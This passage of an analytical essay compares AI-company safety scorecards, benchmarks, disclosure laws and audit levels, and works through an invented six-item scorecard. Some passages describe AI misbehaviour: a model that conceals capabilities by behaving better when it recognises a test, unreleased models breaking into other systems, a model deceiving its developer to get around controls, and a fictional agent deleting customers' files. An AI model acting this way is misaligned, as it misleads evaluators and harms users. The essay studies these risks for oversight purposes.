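The red-teaming results rank the companies in the same order as FLI's scores, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Only 7 of the 5,040 possible orders match FLI's this closely, though DeepSeek and Mistral are practically tied.

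Unfortunately, FLI's reviewers saw these results before they graded. One check is to drop the current harms domain, which includes the results, and average the other five letter grades. That gives the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, with DeepSeek and Mistral tied for last. The rank correlation with the red-teaming results falls only from 0.96 to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), so the reviewers probably didn't just copy the benchmark.

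The choice of test matters, however. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that it ought to refuse, and there Z.ai comes first. The correlation with FLI's scores is about 0.71. (Google DeepMind's published average can't be right, since its scores in all four risk categories are between 0.81 and 0.85. It ranks fourth of the seven anywhere in that range.)

So there is some evidence that FLI's scores reflect how well companies protect the models they release. Money could explain part of this link, because a rich company can afford both a large safety team and a robust product. The evidence also doesn't show whether a company could keep control of a much more capable system. A cleaner test would finalize the grades first and then run new attacks on the companies' next models.

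### Grades for models that companies have replaced

After FLI's cut-off on 3 June 2026 but before it published its grades in July, Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers had graded the companies on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The evidence for OpenAI also included a $25,000 reward for bypassing GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, a programme that was open when the reviewers received the evidence but closed on 22 June. The Hugging Face breach followed in July, and Anthropic's decision to delay training followed in November.

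The evidence for xAI comes from different models, so it is hard to say which one the F applies to. The risk assessment sheet uses Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025. The sheets on watermarking and privacy list Grok 4.2, and the benchmark results are for Grok 4.3.

Some of the evidence goes out of date faster than the rest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They say governance and safety culture change more slowly. A governance grade is probably still informative after six months, but a benchmark score for a model that few people still use is mostly of historical interest.

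Many users of rights scores study the past, so a PTS score for 2024 is still useful to them if it arrives late. Someone choosing an AI supplier in December, however, needs the rating before they decide.

The sudden improvement in the State Department's account of El Salvador looked suspicious partly because police forces rarely change that much in a year. An AI company can add or remove a safeguard overnight, so a large change in its grade is weaker evidence that something went wrong with the rating.

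### Testing the product directly

Outsiders can test a released AI model whenever they want, but researchers can't test how a state treats detainees by sending volunteers into its police cells. AIR-Bench, for example, puts 5,694 requests covering 314 kinds of risk to each model, and the testers record the answers rather than the company. For behaviour that such tests cover, raters depend much less on a company's account of itself than Political Terror Scale coders depend on reports from Amnesty International or the US State Department.

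The tests cover only what outsiders can reach. None of the four sets of benchmarks in FLI's index had a result for Muse Spark, the Meta model that FLI graded. Outsiders also can't test a company's security or its unreleased models, and it was unreleased models that broke into other people's systems. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, although a model can cause harm without being released. They describe four levels of assurance that an audit could offer. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. For internal models, raters are therefore in much the same position as PTS coders and have to work from what insiders choose to write down.

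A model may also behave better when it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list this among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management, since a model might conceal dangerous capabilities. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. A prison governor who cleans up before an inspection does so knowingly, but a model could mislead inspectors without anyone at the company intending it.

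### What the law makes companies disclose

AI companies are subject to governments, and several laws now specify what they must disclose. No authority can fine a state a share of its revenue for giving a false account of its own police.

| Law | What the public gets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the content used to train each model (safety frameworks go to the EU's AI Office) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
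| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Enacted, then amended |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report every year | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The three state laws follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise how it assessed catastrophic risks, what it found and how far outside evaluators were involved. Raters can use these summaries in their scorecards. The requirement also makes omissions easier to score, because a company covered by these laws has no good excuse for not saying whether outsiders tested its model.

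Illinois goes furthest. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries in a machine-readable format and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban on false statements makes it a little safer for FLI to trust what companies say.

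The audits are also new. Neither California nor New York requires them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's bill did at first, but the provision was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a large say, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Raters will still have to judge the framework itself.

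The most useful information for a safety rating will mostly stay confidential. Under the Illinois bill, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and normally send it a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2029 the public will get anonymised totals, which might show how many incidents there were but not which developers had them.

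Even the state may not hear about some near misses. Under most of the bill's definition, an event is an incident only if it causes death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might not count as an incident.

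The EU's rules give officials powers that they don't give the public. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to a Chinese news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. FLI's staff, who have none of the Commission's powers, could have learned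 of it the same way.

These laws may also create a new source bias. The main duties in Illinois apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Raters will therefore have better documents on the largest companies than on smaller ones, much as human rights raters have better information on countries with a free press. The state laws also may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override them, though it would also let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models.

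### Is the analogy still useful?

These differences give people who rate AI companies reason to question whether they should study Amnesty reports. They can't use Fariss's model unchanged, and outsiders can test AI products directly.

But only four of FLI's 37 indicators are sets of benchmarks. For most of the others, someone has to read what a company wrote, interpret vague sentences and decide what to do when the company wrote nothing. PTS coders face the same decisions when they read about a state's police, and the difference in subject matter makes little difference to the task.

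Benchmark scores also depend on these decisions. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which FLI uses, combines five tests. One of them, BBQ, measures social bias with multiple-choice questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on it. Random guessing would score higher, so the zero probably reflects a technical fault. Gemini's published average, 0.87, covers only the other four tests. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70, below every other company's result except Mistral's. Excluding the zero was probably right, but FLI prints both the zero and the 0.87 average in its table without mentioning the exclusion.

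## What would a better scorecard look like in practice?

Several groups have published plans for rating AI companies more carefully than today's scorecards do. So far the plans have produced very few ratings.

### Plans on paper

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators.

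| Group | Criterion | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would the risks stay acceptable? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if the risks changed or a safeguard failed? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? |
| Adherence | Compliance | Do staff have reasons to follow the framework, and does anyone check? |
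| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people responsible have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Is the framework clear and complete enough for outsiders to judge? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and how the company applies it? |

Independent experts, ideally more than twenty, could apply the rubric in a survey. Another option is a Delphi study, in which experts grade the frameworks, read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and grade again. Auditors could also use confidential documents and staff interviews, but only if the company cooperated. The Delphi study looks especially useful because the first grades would show how far experts agree on their own. Agreement after the workshop would mean less, since participants may follow the most prominent person in the room.

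Alaga and colleagues recommend against combining the seven grades. A framework could get an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. Its average would be 2.86, a B-, although nobody should expect such a framework to keep risks acceptable. For readers who want one number anyway, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a company can't make up for a zero. They also put a weight in front of each score, but weights do nothing in a product. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every company's total and leaves the ranking as it was. (To make effectiveness count for more, they would have to raise it to a power.)

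No one seems to have used the rubric to assign grades yet, and Stelling and colleagues describe it as proposed but not applied. They also object that a criterion such as robustness doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it, a weakness the rubric's creators acknowledge.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine material that AI companies can't safely publish, and publish their conclusions. Their four levels of assurance differ in how much the auditors see and what they could still miss.

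| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Very rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months or more | Also samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
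| 3 | Several years | Every model, and any process or decision they ask about | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal from AVERI, a think tank, recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A few assessments have reached level 1, including METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI plans to run pilot audits but isn't mainly trying to be the auditor. Illinois's audit requirement should create more demand for such work from 2028.

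The third plan comes from human rights practice. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), which scores internet and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression, drafted 17 indicators for services such as ChatGPT. *Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* explains that much of the material comes from RDR's existing scorecards. Each indicator consists of several questions, and a company gets full credit, partial credit or "No Disclosure Found" on each, according to RDR's *Call for Feedback* (2023).

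"No Disclosure Found" is a better label than zero because it describes what the researchers know. But the draft also shows how poorly a disclosure score can reflect conduct. If a developer trained its model on personal data without asking anyone, a service that uses the model can still get full credit on one question, as long as the developer clearly explains why it couldn't ask. Ranking Digital Rights allowed this because it wanted standards that companies could meet.

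The organisation planned to publish an AI scorecard in autumn 2023 but doesn't seem to have done so. It has continued its older work. In April 2025 it published an index of big technology companies that covered more than 300 aspects of their policies (World Benchmarking Alliance, *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, 2025), and in June 2026 it published one of 12 telecoms companies (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026).

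### A scorecard with six items

Suppose raters build a scorecard with two commitments, two processes and two outcomes. Each item is worth up to 2 points, and they publish the rules before they start.

| Type | Item | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | If the evidence is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Promise to pause | Company will stop training at a measurable threshold, without exceptions | Promise has exceptions or no measurable threshold | No promise | 0 |
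| Commitment | Promise of outside testing | Before more than 100 staff use a model | Only before public release | No promise | 0 |
| Process | Outside testing of the latest model | Named testers finished before more than 100 staff used it | They finished later, but before release | They finished after release, or never tested it | Unknown |
| Process | Protection of model weights | Outside audit found no serious weakness | Audit found some, and the company set dates for fixing them all | Company left some without a date | Unknown |
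| Outcome | Resistance to attack | Under 10% of new attacks succeed | 10% to 30% succeed | Over 30% succeed | Raters run the test themselves |
| Outcome | Harm to outsiders this year | Auditor checked the incident records and found none | Some harm, all of it since repaired | Harm that nobody has fully repaired | Unknown |

A company that says nothing about a commitment scores zero on it, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they have never seen. For things a company may have done or suffered without telling anyone, the scorecard records silence as unknown.

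Aspen and Spruce are invented companies. Aspen publishes a lot, including its failures. Spruce publishes little beyond a one-page framework. Two coders read the same files and score them separately, using a question mark for "unknown".

| Item | Evidence on Aspen | Coders' scores | Evidence on Spruce | Coders' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | Will stop at a stated threshold, "subject to board review" | 1, 1 | Will stop at a stated threshold | 2, 2 |
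| Promise of outside testing | Before more than 100 staff use a model | 2, 2 | Nothing | 0, 0 |
| Outside testing | A named laboratory finished a month after most staff had the model, but before release | 1, 1 | Thanks "external partners" for their feedback | ?, 1 |
| Protection of weights | Audit found two serious weaknesses; company set dates for fixing both | 1, 1 | "We take security seriously" | ?, ? |
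| Resistance to attack | 24% of attacks succeeded | 1, 1 | 8% of attacks succeeded | 2, 2 |
| Harm to outsiders | Its AI agent deleted 40 customers' files; the company recovered them for 36 | 1, 0 | Nothing | ?, ? |

The coders agree on 10 of 12 scores, or 83%, which gives a kappa of about 0.76 if "unknown" counts as a fourth possible score. Twelve scores are far too few for that figure to be reliable, and one more disagreement would lower it to roughly 0.65. The coders will learn more from discussing the two scores they disagree on than from the kappa.

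The first coder gave Aspen a point for recovering most of the files, but the rule requires the company to repair all the harm, so the final score is 0. The second coder assumed that Spruce's "external partners" had tested the model, but they may only have tried it informally. The coders can't tell without a name or a date, so they settle on "unknown", and the raters add a sentence to the rule for next time.

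| | Aspen | Spruce |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Processes (out of 4) | 2 | 0–4 |
| Outcomes (out of 4) | 1 | 2–4 |
| Total (out of 12) | 6 | 4–10 |

Aspen has made stronger promises, but Spruce has better outcomes, even under the worst assumption about its missing incident records. Nobody outside Spruce knows how its processes compare with Aspen's, so nobody can say which company is ahead overall. The separate scores also show that Aspen broke a promise. It got 2 for promising outside testing before wide internal use and 1 for what it did.

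### Checking the raters against last year

Aspen's total fell from 7 last year to 6 this year because the coding became stricter. The raters can tell because they also score Elm, a fictional company described in a two-page file they wrote last year. Elm's promise to pause contains the same phrase about board review as Aspen's, and neither company's framework has changed. Last year's coders treated the review as a formality and gave both promises a 2, while this year's coders treat it as an exception and give both a 1. The raters should publish the 6 with a note that Aspen's file from last year would also get a 6 today.

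Elm can reveal a change in standards only on points that its file covers. The file should therefore be full of wording that coders find hard to judge, such as "where appropriate" or "trusted partners".

The attack test needs a different check, because people keep inventing better attacks. Raters could keep a copy of an old open-weight model and try each year's attacks on it. If 20% succeeded last year and 30% succeed this year, the attacks have improved, since the model hasn't changed. If the attack success rate for a company's model rose by about as much, the company's safeguards probably haven't weakened.

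### The same evidence as a single grade

The raters could turn these scores into a letter grade by counting 2 points as an A, 1 as a C and 0 as an F, then averaging all six items on FLI's scale.

| Treatment of unknown items | Aspen | Spruce |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as F | 2.00, C | 1.33, D+ |
| Leave them out | 2.00, C | 2.67, C+ |

Spruce can finish above or below Aspen, depending on a rule that most readers will never look up. Either grade would also leave out the raters' most useful findings. A business that fears someone will hijack its AI agent might reasonably prefer Spruce's model, which resisted attacks much better than Aspen's. A regulator should ask Spruce who tested the model and when.

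### How much work would it take?

Two coders scoring the nine companies in FLI's index on six items would make only 108 judgements. A serious scorecard would have more items. SaferAI's researchers produced 780 scores, so scoring everything twice would take 1,560 judgements, plus the work of resolving disagreements.

If each judgement takes ten minutes (a guess), the second coder would add 130 hours. Wan and colleagues disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. At the same rate, SaferAI would have about 83 disputes. SaferAI's scale has seven marks instead of a yes or no, so the rate would probably be higher, perhaps 40%, or 312 disputes. If two people spent fifteen minutes on each dispute, resolving them would take between about 40 and 160 hours. In total, double coding would take four to seven extra weeks of one person's time. That seems feasible for a team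 that has already written more than 100,000 words explaining its scores.

The Transparency Index shows that a small team can do this kind of scoring. Its researchers made 2,600 independent judgements for the 2025 edition. The project took a year, but the initial scoring took only July and August. They spent much of the rest of the year designing indicators, gathering evidence and discussing scores with companies.

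AI agents can already shorten the search for evidence. For six companies, the researchers compared their own findings with an agent's. On average, the agent found evidence the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, while they found evidence it had missed on 8. But the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. It used a 2025 model, so an agent with a current model would probably do better.

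After seeing their initial scores, companies also clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points, about a quarter of the final average of 41. Some of the increase must reflect evidence the researchers had missed, but companies with more staff to argue their case may also gain more. A scorecard could publish scores from before and after companies reply, so readers can see which ones gained.

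Gathering confidential evidence costs far more than careful coding, so a group with a small budget should pay for a second coder first. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, level 1 audits of all nine companies in FLI's index would cost between $2.7 million and $5.4 million.

### Would anyone read it?

Ratings work partly through embarrassment, and "Spruce gets a D+" is a better headline than "Aspen 6, Spruce 4 to 10". A profile could therefore be more accurate than a letter grade but have less effect on what developers do.

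But journalists don't always need a grade. Axios put the companies' retreat from their safety pledges in the headline of its story on FLI's July 2026 index, and mentioned the letter grades further down. "Spruce won't say who tested its model" might work just as well as a headline. Raters could also keep a ranking and order it by the low end of each range. Aspen would then come first with 6 and Spruce second with 4, and Spruce could move up by publishing its testing record, if the record is good. The raters would have to state clearly that the order reflects what each company has shown, not necessarily how safe it is.

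Dropping the total probably wouldn't work. Alaga and colleagues expect that readers who see seven separate grades may average them in their heads, giving each the same weight. It is better for the raters to provide a total with a range than to leave readers to come up with a single number themselves.

### Gaming a published rubric

A company that knows the scoring rules can write its policies to earn points. Half of the 4 points that Spruce is sure of come from one sentence about pausing, which its lawyers could have written in an afternoon. If the scorecard added all the points into one total, that sentence would count as much as a clean security audit.

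Separate scores limit the damage, because a better promise can't raise the score for processes or outcomes. But companies would find other loopholes. For example, a company might give a new model to exactly 100 staff and limit it to them for months while outsiders finished testing. The raters would then have to change the rule and rescore the old evidence under the new one.

Keeping the rules secret would be worse, because companies wouldn't know what to improve and outsiders couldn't check whether the raters had treated everyone alike. Raters can publish the rules and hide only the test material. For the six-item scorecard, they would write new attacks each year and release them after the test. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company has picked.

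### Capture

Spruce's range could narrow if someone trustworthy examined its internal records. But that reviewer would need Spruce's permission and would probably want to keep their access. Such relationships can create conflicts of interest, as when the World Bank sold advice to governments it ranked.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. Three of the proposal's authors have a possible conflict of interest themselves, because they work at METR, which carried out one of the reviews the proposal counts among the first audits.

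A New York State bill, A. 11636, would give outside verifiers unredacted documents and bar companies from making the verifiers' pay depend on the results. Until 2029, however, a company could choose its own verifier, with some restrictions. A verifier who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

Raters can reduce the risk by dividing the work. An auditor would see Spruce's records and report only facts, such as "the testers finished on 3 March, when 60 staff had access", without awarding points. The public coders would then apply the rule and give Spruce a 2 for outside testing. An auditor who favored Spruce could grade it generously without saying anything false, but misreporting a date would be a lie that the testers would recognize.

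The raters should publish both ranges, 4 to 10 from public evidence alone and 6 to 10 with the auditor's facts included. A reader who distrusts the auditor can use the wider range.

### What the current scorecards have

The Transparency Index comes closest to this standard in its scoring rules, and SaferAI comes closest in explaining its scores. Neither was designed to measure whether a company's models cause harm. FLI's index tries to measure this, but its scoring rules are much looser.

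| Feature | FLI AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scoring rule for each item | No, experts weigh the items themselves | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Separate scores for commitments, processes and outcomes | No | Covers commitments only | No | Covers disclosure only |
| Two independent coders and a published agreement rate | No, reviewers' grades are confidential | No | No, one main scorer | Yes, 89.4% |
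| "Unknown" kept apart from "no" | Left to each reviewer | No, silence scores 0% | Unclear | Not needed, since it measures disclosure |
| Fixed test case in every round | None published | None published | Unclear | None published |
| Items kept from the previous edition | 35 of 37 | Scope changed after 2024; method now meant to stay fixed | Rebuilt in 2025 | 9 of 100 unchanged |
| Results of tests run by outsiders | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
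| Scores published beneath the total | Six domain letters | All 780 marks | Seven category percentages | All 100 indicators |
| Range for missing evidence | No | No | No | No |
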